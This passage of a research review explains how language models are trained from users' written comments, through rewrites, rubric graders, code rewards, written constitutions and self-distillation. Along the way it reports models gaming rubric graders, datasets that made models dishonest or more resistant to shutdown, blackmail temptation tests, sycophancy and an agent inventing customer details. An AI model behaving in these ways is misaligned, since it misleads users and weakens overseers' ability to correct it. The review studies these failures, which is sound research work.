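If newer models could tell when a comment applies, the owner could save hers as a note and skip the special training. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving ten models saved preferences, such as a liking for jokes or emojis, and asking them to write to recipients such as tax officials and loan officers. People had marked in advance which preferences suited each message. The models often used unsuitable ones, and one loan application began "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" Gemini 3 Pro used 86% of the preferences it should have left out.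 GPT-5.2, which best balanced using suitable preferences with leaving out unsuitable ones, used 41%.

Instructing the models to use only suitable preferences cut Gemini's error rate from 86% to 13% and GPT-5.2's from 41% to 22%, while both continued to use most of the suitable preferences. Newer versions of these models may do better. Yoon and colleagues kept only clear cases on which all three annotators agreed, so borderline requests like Ruth's unpaid bill would probably be harder.

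The models seem better at identifying where a preference applies than their replies suggest. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) asked models only to label each saved preference as "apply" or "suppress". Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter open-weight model from Google, correctly labelled 99% of the unsuitable preferences in Yoon and colleagues' test. But when it wrote the messages, those preferences scored an average of 9.44 out of 10 for how much they appeared.

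To find out why, Jang and colleagues measured how strongly a model leaned towards applying each preference:

$$s = \log p(\text{Apply}) - \log p(\text{Suppress})$$

Jang and colleagues found that an instruction to write a reply afterwards raised the score $s$ even before the model had written anything. The instruction hardly affected how well the scores separated suitable preferences from unsuitable ones. Suppose the model applies any preference with a score above 0, and an unsuitable preference scores −1 while a suitable one scores 3. If the instruction adds 2 to both, the scores become 1 and 5, so the model applies both preferences even though it still rates the suitable one higher. Subtracting 2 would correct the error. Jang and colleagues estimated the shift from separate examples and subtracted it, which reduced unwanted use of preferences while largely preserving wanted use.

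If a developer generates training examples by giving a model the owner's comment and a mixture of emails, the model may apply the comment where it shouldn't, and the assistant will learn the mistake. Stephan and colleagues' method avoids this because the model isn't given the comment when it writes replies to requests outside the comment's scope.

### Whole datasets from one sentence

Researchers now routinely generate training data from a single instruction. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) used a language model to produce 1,000 questions and answers from guidelines describing one behaviour, such as a preference for owls. *First-Order Steering* (2026) used one system prompt per behaviour and had a model answer existing chat messages in the required style. *Latent Harness* (2026) used instructions of at most 60 tokens, such as a request to break a problem into numbered steps. A model answered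 questions with the instruction in its context, and a small addition to the same model learned to reproduce the correct answers without the instruction.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) went further and trained a model to write its own fine-tuning data. They rewarded the model when training on that data improved its performance. The bakery has no comparable way to measure the tone of its emails.

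Developers can also use a complaint to generate examples where it doesn't apply. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) takes a reply that failed and writes a new request that the same reply would satisfy. The letter that was too stiff for Ruth might be right for a hotel placing its first order. The developer can then train on two comparisons, preferring the warm reply for Ruth and the formal reply for the hotel. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) also generates examples to show where a rule stops applying, but uses them to improve a model's prompt instead of its parameters.

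Even a dataset that looks harmless can have effects that have little to do with its subject. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of business-skills examples that made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, an effect found only after the model's release. Ye and colleagues then searched for more such datasets and found 6,575, each of which made a small model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. Most of their search methods produced datasets of only about 150 examples. On a sample of 64 datasets, machine learning researchers predicted a side effect correctly in 63% of trials and a leading language model in 86%, compared with 50% for guessing.

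Ye and colleagues were looking for surprising effects, so their collection doesn't show how often ordinary data causes them. But it reveals a gap in the tests of overgeneralisation. Stephan and colleagues checked whether a comment about emojis changed emoji use elsewhere, but not whether it changed anything else. An assistant that had learned to be friendlier to Ruth could pass such a test even if it had also become more willing to promise her bread the bakery had sold out of.

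## Turning comments into a grader

A developer can also use a comment to build a grader, a model or program that scores outputs in place of a person. A rewrite improves one reply, but a grader can score any number of new drafts, and the policy-gradient update then makes the high-scoring ones more likely. One comment, or a mistake in interpreting it, can therefore affect thousands of scores.

The grader can be a language model with written criteria in its prompt, a short program, or a reward model fine-tuned on people's comments.

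### A rubric for the bakery

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading an output. *Beyond Preferences*, a 2026 paper on learning principles from people's reasons, includes a prompt that makes a language model split a person's wishes into separate principles. For example, a request to be respectful, avoid bad language and take care with sensitive topics becomes three principles.

The bakery owner's comment contains only one wish, so the model would have to work out what counts as stiff. It might write this rubric for replies to anyone who has been a customer for at least two years:

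| Criterion | Importance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds like someone who knows the customer | Essential | 1.0 |
| Avoids stock phrases such as "We acknowledge receipt" | Pitfall | 0.9 |
| Greets the customer by first name | Important | 0.7 |
| Mentions something the customer has bought before | Optional | 0.3 |

Only the first criterion comes more or less directly from the comment. The others are guesses, as is the two-year limit.

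The four levels of importance and their weights come from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*. In their basic method, a language model acting as judge checks each criterion separately. The score is the share of the total weight that the draft earns:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the draft meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The letter to Ruth scores 0. The owner's own version ("Hi Ruth, two sourdoughs for Saturday, no problem. See you then!") meets every criterion except the last, so it scores 2.6/2.9, or 0.90.

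The judge can also read the whole rubric and give the draft a single mark out of 10. Then nobody has to choose weights, but it is harder to tell why a draft got its mark.

### Rewards written as code

For simulated robots, researchers often have a language model write the grader as a program. *Eureka* (2023) is an early example. *Text2Reward* (2023) uses code because people can read it. The simulator also supplies the position of an object, such as a cup, as numbers, so the program doesn't have to recognise the object in an image.

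*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes the steps for writing a reward program with language models. One model reads a description of the system and lists what each of its numbers means. Another uses this list and a description of the goal to write several candidate programs. Basic tests then check that each program runs and returns the right type of output, and the model fixes any that fail. These tests can't show whether a program rewards the right behaviour.

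Code can also reward partial progress. A robot that earns a reward only for picking up the cup may never do so by chance, so the program can reward it for getting closer:

$$r = e^{-d/T}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the robot's hand to the cup, and $T$ sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. If $T$ is 10 cm, the reward is 0.37 at 10 cm and 0.90 at 1 cm. In its prompt, *Eureka* recommends exponential functions for this kind of scaling and asks for each component of the reward as well as the total.

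A program for the bakery might look like this:

```python
def reward(draft, customer):
    if customer.years < 2:
        return 0
    score = 0
    if customer.first_name in draft.greeting:
        score += 1
    if "acknowledge receipt" in draft.text.lower():
        score -= 1
    return score
```

Every draft to a new customer gets 0, so this reward doesn't favor any of them over the others. The reward therefore handles scope, but no variable measures warmth, so "Hi Ruth, your communication has been duly noted" would get full marks.

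### Updating the grader with new comments

Training can make any of these graders less reliable. At first, drafts that score well are usually ones the owner would like too. Once the assistant has learned the owner's preferences that the grader scores correctly, it can raise its score further only by exploiting the grader's mistakes. Over-optimisation happens when the scores keep rising but the outputs get worse.

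Christine Ye and Joe Benton tested a remedy in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They trained a model against a grader until over-optimisation began, collected an expert's comments on the model's latest outputs, updated the grader and repeated the process. However, the expert was a stronger language model, so the experiments don't show how well this works with people's comments.

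To estimate how one training step changes the expert's average score $J$, they used this approximation:

$$\Delta J \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{expert}}\,A_{\text{grader}}\big]$$

$A_{\text{grader}}$ is the grader's score for an output minus its average score for outputs from the same prompt, $R_{\text{expert}}$ is the expert's score, and $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose the grader gives three drafts of an email to Ruth scores of 1, 2 and 3, so $A_{\text{grader}}$ is −1, 0 and 1. If the owner would give them 1, 3 and 5, the average of $A_{\text{grader}}R_{\text{expert}}$ is about 1.3, and training should help. Later, all the drafts may be warm and differ mainly in how many exclamation marks they contain. If the grader still gives them 1, 2 and 3 but the owner would give them 4, 3 and 2, the average is about −0.7, and training makes the emails worse.

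In practice, the approximation was too optimistic. It often predicted improvement while the expert's scores were falling.

Ye and Benton used two tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and the expert was Claude Opus 4.1. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the first experiment for AI safety research projects, and the expert was Claude Opus 4.5. In both tasks, the expert wrote a detailed critique and gave a score out of 100. The grader was based on the same model that wrote the story or plan.

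Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans, but needed on the order of 100,000 graded outputs. Ye and Benton treated these gains as the maximum and measured how much of them each grader achieved:

| Grader | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's grading instructions, without any comments | 8% | 39% |
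| Rubric, updated each round | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert gradings | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Examples of expert grading for each prompt | About 35% | No improvement |
| Fine-tuned on the expert's gradings | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

To write the rubrics, the expert model read 10 outputs with its own critiques and the grader's, then wrote instructions to bring the grader's judgements closer to its own. Ye and Benton generated several rubrics this way and combined the three that agreed best with the expert. They used far more expert gradings to choose between rubrics and detect over-optimisation than to write them. Most of the improvement came in the first round, and later rubrics did little to correct the grader.

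For Haiku, the rubrics did no better than the expert's basic instructions. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit guidance. If so, a current model might grade the bakery's emails about as well with the owner's original sentence as with the four-line rubric.

Fine-tuning worked much better, but it needed more data. The smallest version for stories began with 3,000 expert gradings and added 1,500 each round. Fine-tuning on only a few gradings made the grader agree less with the expert.

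The comments made a large difference. When Ye and Benton trained a story grader on the expert's scores alone, over-optimisation began within 200 training steps in every round. This grader learned from as many graded stories as the version that achieved the full gain.

Ye and Benton also tried leaving out the expert's scores. The grader read the expert's comments and wrote its own assessments and scores. They removed any assessments that mentioned the comments, then trained the grader to produce the rest without seeing the comments. This is self-distillation applied to a grader. For stories, this method achieved about 80% of the possible gain, the same as training on the expert's complete grading records. So a person might be able to train a grader without giving any scores.

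But the amount of feedback would be a problem. At one minute each, 3,000 comments would take the owner 50 hours, and the expert model's critiques were much longer than hers. People may also be less consistent than the expert model, whose scores for the same story typically varied by 4 or 5 points. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

### How written principles enter training

AI companies also use written principles to train models that serve millions of people. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a model to avoid harmful answers using about ten short principles instead of people's judgements of which answers were harmful. Training with human feedback typically needed tens of thousands of such judgements.

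Their method had two stages. First, a model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer according to a principle and rewrote it. One request was for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommended an app, then rewrote its answer to advise against hacking because it invades the neighbour's privacy. After several rounds of criticism and rewriting with randomly chosen principles, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the final rewrites.

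In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each request, and a language model chose the one that better followed a principle. These choices replaced people's comparisons of harmfulness in otherwise ordinary RLHF. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting model to earlier models trained on human judgements of harm. But the reward model still learned helpfulness from people's judgements.

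Principles can be very broad. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a follow-up in which the only instruction was roughly to do what is good for humanity. This worked quite well, but detailed principles gave developers more control over particular behaviours. A bakery needs that control if, for example, it wants first names for old customers and formal letters for the tax office.

Anthropic, which developed Constitutional AI, has since moved away from a list of separate principles. In January 2026, it published a much longer constitution for its Claude models that explains the reasons behind the behaviour it wants. Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible responses, among other things.

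Some evidence suggests that explaining reasons helps. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that tempted it to do things like blackmail someone. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting similar temptations reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the examples also discussed ethics and values, the best set reduced it to about 3%. These were ethical dilemmas, so the result may not apply to email style, but it is one reason to keep the explanation in a person's comment instead of recording only a click.

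OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls "an interface, not an implementation". The Spec is mainly for people to read and debate, and OpenAI uses different training techniques for different behaviours. OpenAI says its models don't fully follow the Spec because training can lag behind changes to the text, can't cover every situation, and sometimes teaches a model to do the right thing for the wrong reason.

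On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version drops most of the detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to people's preferences, and adds guidance on using conversations and memories to understand those preferences. When choosing the tone of a letter to Ruth, for example, the model would therefore rely more on the owner's comments and less on OpenAI's rules. OpenAI is still exploring new ways to train models on these values.

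A model could also learn to follow whatever principles a user supplies. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model on randomly chosen sets of principles collected from people, so that it learns to check its draft against the principles it is given and revise the draft. The owner could then write her own principles and change them without retraining the model, but she would need to include them in the input each time.

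### Evidence for rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues tested rubrics on medical and scientific questions, which often have no simple automatic check for a whole answer. For each question, a language model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, using a good answer as a guide. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, using GPT-4o-mini to judge its answers.

The best rubric method outperformed training on a single overall score without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These are relative gains, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20 to about 26. Using one fixed list of general criteria for every question worked less well because the list left out what particular questions required.

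A further experiment compared different sources of rubrics on 1,000 HealthBench conversations:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall score | 23.9% |
| Overall score, with a good answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| Rubric a model wrote without a good answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric a person wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric a model wrote from a good answer | 35.9% |

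Rubrics that a model wrote from good answers did about as well as rubrics that people wrote. This is encouraging for non-experts, who may find it easier to supply a good example, such as the bakery owner's rewritten email, than to write criteria. But when the model wrote a rubric without a good answer, it did hardly better than an overall score given by comparing the response with a good answer.

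Rubrics can also help when part of an answer is easy to check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study that used automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination worked better than either method alone.

HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, so a model trained on rubrics may have an advantage there. The GPQA-Diamond gain is better evidence of broader improvement because that test has right answers, but the gain was much smaller.

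### What a rubric leaves out

The owner complained about tone, so her rubric has no criterion for confirming the order. The assistant could write, "Hi Ruth, lovely to hear from you! Hope you enjoyed last week's rye." If Ruth did buy rye last week, this reply scores a perfect 1.0, higher than the owner's own email, even though it never mentions the sourdoughs.

Adding the missing criterion creates a problem with weights. Suppose the rubric gains a fifth criterion, the right collection day, with a weight of 1.0. A warm reply with the wrong day could still score 2.9/3.9, or 0.74, while a stiff letter with the right day would score only 0.26. Ruth would prefer the stiff letter. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a weighted sum lets a response make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. It also considers groups of criteria that earn credit only if a response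 meets all of them. If the bakery's grader gave credit for tone only when the day was right, the warm reply would score 0 and the stiff letter would still score 0.26.

Collecting more of the owner's choices might not reveal her criteria. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) had two language models infer principles from the same set of people's preferences. One model's principles emphasised relationships and understanding a user's concerns, while the other's emphasised practical advice and avoiding repetition. Yet the two sets of principles predicted people's choices with nearly the same accuracy (65.7% and 66.0%). So two graders could agree on the owner's past choices and still disagree about her next email.

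*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that missing criteria matter. It comes from Scale AI, as does *Rubrics as Rewards*, and the two papers share several authors. The researchers trained models on medical and science questions, then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare answers from before and after training.

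In the medical experiment with a strong grader, these judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

A likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. Such criteria made up 90.2% of the total weight, while criteria that checked for errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. It is easy to list facts an answer should contain but very hard to list every way it could be misleading or long-winded. During training, answers became longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues haven't shown that the imbalance caused these changes, and their judges were language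 models, which may share biases.

Complaints may be a good source of the missing criteria. "Don't be so stiff" describes something to avoid, as would "Don't gush" or "Don't make things up."

### Learning to satisfy the wording

Even when a rubric includes the right criteria, the grader may apply them badly. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a model with a weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, the same judge that Gunjal and colleagues used. They looked at the criteria that this grader newly marked as met. Early in training on medical questions, all three stronger judges rejected 39% of these, weighted by importance. By the end, they rejected 65%. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

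The mistaken credits fell into three groups of similar size. In the bakery, they might look like this:

| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | The rubric asks for the loaves and the day, but the reply mentions only the loaves |
| Assumes something the reply doesn't state | 34.6% | "See you soon" counts as confirming Saturday |
| Accepts something only loosely related | 29.4% | "Dear friend" counts as using Ruth's first name |

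The weaker grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, in nearly the same proportions. The model trained with the weaker grader improved on HealthBench for the first 200 steps, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger grader kept improving. This makes the favourable results in *Rubrics as Rewards* harder to interpret, because how useful a rubric appears can depend on how long the model trains.

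Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides some of the criteria at each training step, so the model can't keep optimising for exactly the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to find and repair defects in a rubric before training begins. But hiding criteria can't add one that nobody wrote down. If the assistant starts sending Ruth chatty emails that don't confirm her order, the owner will probably notice and complain, and that complaint can become the missing criterion.

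## Learning from what users write back

Rewrites and graders both add a step between a user's comment and the model. But a model can often improve its answer as soon as a complaint is in its input. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses this ability and needs only the conversation, without labels, graders or rewritten replies.

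### From a reply to a weight update

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The model answers, "YES, water is wet." The user writes back, "I said YES or NO only."

The method runs the model over its own answer twice. On the first pass, the input is the user's question. On the second, the input also includes the complaint, with a note that this is a future message from the user and should guide the answer. The model writes nothing new on either pass. Software only records how probable each token of the original answer was, and compares the two figures:

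$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ without the complaint, $q_i$ is its probability with the complaint, and $A_i$ is its credit. If the comma after "YES" has a probability of 0.20 without the complaint and 0.05 with it, its credit is $\log(0.05/0.20) = -1.39$. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.60 to 0.66, its credit is about 0.10.

These credits take the place of the single score in the policy-gradient update:

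$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_i A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log p_i$$

Training makes "YES" slightly more likely and the comma after it much less likely. A thumbs-down would have made both less likely, because it penalizes every token equally. The gradient also uses the model's probabilities without the complaint in its context, so the model learns to give the short answer before anyone complains.

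Given the bakery owner's comment, the model should become much less likely to write "acknowledge" in the letter to Ruth, while the probability of "order" should hardly change. Kleine Buening and colleagues show the opposite case, in which a user responded to a chatty work email by asking for a formal, professional tone. "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" received strongly negative credit. When the user instead followed an email request with "What is 27\*4?", the credits were close to zero throughout the email. Unrelated messages therefore do little harm, so a developer can train on conversations without first picking out the complaints.

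This is a form of self-distillation in which the model trains on the answer it has already given, and the comment only changes the credit for each word. In the version that Song and colleagues used, the model instead writes a second answer after reading the criticism and trains on that.

### The loss and the hidden reward

The same update follows from a loss. At each position in the answer, let $p_v$ be the probability the model gives to token $v$ without the user's message, and $q_v$ the probability with it. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, added up over all positions:

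$$L = \sum_i \sum_v p_v \log \frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

Suppose the only choices after "YES" were a comma, with probability 0.20, and the end of the answer, with probability 0.80. The complaint changes these to 0.05 and 0.95. This position then adds $0.20\log(0.20/0.05) + 0.80\log(0.80/0.95) = 0.14$ to the loss. The loss is zero when the model answers without the complaint exactly as it would with it.

Training treats $q_v$ as fixed. Otherwise, the model could also lower the loss by learning to ignore complaints. With $q_v$ fixed, the slope of the loss at one position is

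$$\nabla_\theta \sum_v p_v \log \frac{p_v}{q_v} = \sum_v p_v \log\frac{p_v}{q_v}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_v = -\sum_v p_v A_v \nabla_\theta \log p_v$$

where $A_v = \log(q_v/p_v)$ is the credit for token $v$. A second term drops out because the probabilities always add up to 1. Moving against this slope is the policy-gradient update, averaged over every token the model might have written. In practice, Kleine Buening and colleagues use only the tokens in the actual answer, which gives the same result on average when the model being trained wrote that answer.

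They also argue that the method increases a hidden reward $r$, meaning how much the user values a reply. Let $p(y)$ be the probability of a whole reply $y$ without the user's next message $o$, and $q(y)$ its probability with that message in view. (All the probabilities also depend on the conversation so far, which the formulas leave out.) The argument needs two assumptions. The first is that users tend to send messages with a high reward:

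$$P(o \mid y) \propto P(o)\, e^{r(y,o)}$$

Here $P(o \mid y)$ is the chance that the user sends $o$ after reply $y$, and $P(o)$ is the chance without knowing the reply. The second assumption is that the model uses the message as evidence according to Bayes' rule:

$$q(y) \propto p(y)\, P(o \mid y)$$

Together they give the credit for a whole reply, averaged over the messages the user might send next:

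$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(o \mid y)}{P(o)}\right] = r(y) - \log Z(y)$$

Here $r(y)$ is the average of $r(y,o)$ over the messages the user might send, and $Z(y)$ is the average of $e^{r(y,o)}$ over the messages that would be typical if the reply were unknown. Kleine Buening and colleagues call both assumptions idealised and offer the result as an interpretation.

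It is a weak one. $Z$ depends on the reply, so it doesn't cancel when training compares two replies, unlike the extra term in direct preference optimisation. The equations can also reward a bad reply. Suppose the assistant writes a stiff draft half the time and a warm one half the time, and the owner always complains about the stiff one and gives thanks for the warm one. By Bayes' rule, a complaint raises the probability that the assistant wrote the stiff draft from 0.5 to 1, so that draft gets a credit of $\log 2 = 0.69$, the same as the warm draft gets when the owner gives thanks.

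The real method avoids this because its prompt presents the complaint as guidance for the answer rather than as a clue to what the answer was. The argument for the method therefore depends on experiments.

### Training on 14,000 conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues used WildFeedback, a collection of real chats in which users corrected the model, showed dissatisfaction or asked for revisions. About 14,000 of the chats included a reply from the user, yielding about 50,000 examples. The answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 rather than the models being trained, so the update only approximates the one derived above.

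| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, random chats | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 |
| Olmo3-7B (DPO version) | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 |

AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge how often the tested model's answers are better than a reference model's, adjusting for length. IFEval checks whether answers follow precise instructions, such as a word limit. The hard prompts are mostly mathematics and programming.

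The gains are modest apart from Qwen3-4B's rise on AlpacaEval, and that model got worse on hard prompts. The researchers also chose the learning rate by trying several on Qwen3-4B, then used it for the other models, which may have favoured this smaller model. Still, the complaints clearly mattered, because Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 when the researchers trained it only to imitate the answers in the same chats.

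The third row shows the results for 14,000 chats picked at random rather than selected for feedback. Most scores still rose slightly, so the method still works with irrelevant messages included, but it works better with chats that contain complaints.

The method can also adapt a model to one person. In a summarising task, a simulated user preferred short, casual summaries that a beginner could follow. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time, and after 200 exchanges more than 95%. When the simulated user switched to the opposite taste after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. But Qwen3-8B both played the user and judged the summaries, with the same description of the user's taste in its instructions for each role. A real user would be less consistent and wouldn't comment on every summary.

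### Why a pointed critique teaches more

If the credit for each word comes from the comment, the way the comment is written should affect what the model learns. Kara and Ersoy (2026) tested this in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 282 mathematics problems with three kinds of feedback: a pass/fail reward for the final answer, a correct worked solution, and a step-by-step critique of the model's own attempt from a larger model that could see the solution.

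| Feedback | Correct answers, out of 12 attempts per problem | Problems where the most common answer was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail reward | 19.7% | 26.7% |
| Worked solution | 30.6% | 43.3% |
| Step-by-step critique | 35.8% | 56.7% |

The pass/fail reward had a particular disadvantage because Kara and Ersoy chose problems that the model usually got wrong. Training with that reward compares the score of each of eight attempts at a problem with their average. A model that solves a problem one time in ten will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time ($0.9^8 = 0.43$). Every score then equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the reward, while a critique can still teach it something.

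More surprisingly, a critique worked better than a perfect solution. The credits for individual tokens suggest why. A worked solution usually takes a different route and uses different wording from the model's own attempt, so showing the model the solution made nearly every word of its attempt less likely, including the correct steps. The critique repeated the correct steps word for word and replaced only the first wrong one, so the correct steps received positive credit and the negative credit fell mostly where the reasoning went wrong.

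Small changes to the critique undid this. When the critique stated that a step was correct without copying it, the correct step received negative credit. When the critique quoted the wrong step before correcting it, even the wrong step received positive credit. Kara and Ersoy suspect this happens because language models tend to repeat text already in their input.

If the same applies to emails, this method would learn less precisely from the owner's rewritten email than it seems. The rewrite never uses the words "order" or "collection", so both might lose credit, although neither was stiff. A complaint that quotes "We acknowledge receipt" could also backfire by putting the phrase into the model's input. Nobody has tested either case.

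The test used only 30 problems, and for each kind of feedback Kara and Ersoy reported the best score on those same problems at any stage of training. The critique led to 19 more correct answers out of 360 than the worked solution did. Its lead over pass/fail was much larger, but the bakery owner is unlikely to write a step-by-step critique, and the larger model needed the solution to write one.

Other researchers apply self-distillation to agents, programs that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) replaces the user's message with the response to an action, such as the output of a program. But that response may not reveal what the agent did wrong. In an example from *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), an agent invented a customer's details, and the database returned only "user not found". That paper's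 method condenses what happened later into feedback on each earlier step.

### Training models to use feedback in a conversation

Self-distillation can't teach a model anything from a comment it doesn't understand. If "Don't be so stiff" doesn't change the model's probabilities, every credit is zero. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) shows how a leading model can miss an obvious request. When a user typed "be concise" after a long explanation, one model shortened the explanation, while another promised to keep its replies concise but left the explanation as it was.

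Researchers at Google DeepMind treated the use of feedback as a skill that training can improve. A student model tries to solve a mathematics problem. If the answer is wrong, a teacher model comments on it without giving away the solution, and the student tries again. The student earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the right answer within a set number of turns, and 0 otherwise. The teacher can be the same model as the student, because its only advantage is seeing the solution. When the researchers checked several models as teachers, the models revealed the answer in about 0.3% of cases.

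After this training, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of difficult applied mathematics problems when both received comments. The skill also carried over to other subjects:

| Task, with comments from a teacher | Before | Ordinary training on single answers | Training with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Competitive programming (Codeforces) | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
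| Language puzzles (Linguini) | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

One reason may be that the trained model was more likely to change its answer when corrected. In one conversation, the original model repeated the same wrong answer after two rounds of correct advice, while the trained model revised its approach each time and eventually solved the problem.

This willingness could be harmful if the user is wrong. Klissarov and colleagues suggest the training may encourage sycophancy. Their teacher always had the right answer, so the model had little reason to learn when to resist. The training is permanent, but what the model later learns from a user's comments is lost when the conversation ends. Self-distillation could make those improvements last, and a model that responds better to comments should also produce more useful credits. The two methods could work well together, though neither team combined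 them.

### Is user feedback too noisy?

All this assumes that what users write is worth learning from. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found reasons to doubt this. They labelled every user message in 108 real conversations. In long conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback. Most of the feedback was negative.

Praise was a poor guide for training. On one site where people compare chatbots, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get round a model's safety rules, and users were praising the model to encourage it to continue. A developer who trained on all the praise would reinforce the model's compliance with such requests.

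Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints could help a model write better answers. For each request that had led to a complaint, GPT-4o-mini wrote one new answer from the request alone and another after also seeing the old answer and the complaint. A reward model then compared the two. It preferred the answer informed by the complaint only 48% of the time when the reward model was also shown the complaint, and 19% of the time when it wasn't.

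Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on the new answers from two collections of chats, with mixed results. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, using the complaints improved the score in three of four cases and left the fourth almost unchanged. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, using them lowered the score in all four cases, once from 51.7 to 31.8. They suggest that models trained to guess unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

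Some of the noise came from the experiment itself. GPT-4o-mini also had to find the complaints, and in a test on the hand-labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, while 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. It was also much stronger than most of the models that people had complained about, so it might have avoided many of the faults without help.

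Shachar Don-Yehiya, Leshem Choshen and Omri Abend argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the problem lies in the evaluation. They had two models revise 1,000 answers from real chats, with and without the user's feedback. One judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision dealt with the user's complaint. In a separate test, the same model compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint.

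| Measure | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Issue fixed without the feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Issue fixed with the feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the revision that used the feedback | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Same, where only that revision fixed the issue | 34.0% | 54.0% |

Feedback helped both models fix more issues, but the judge usually preferred the revisions that ignored it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the judge usually preferred those revisions even when they left the issue unfixed.

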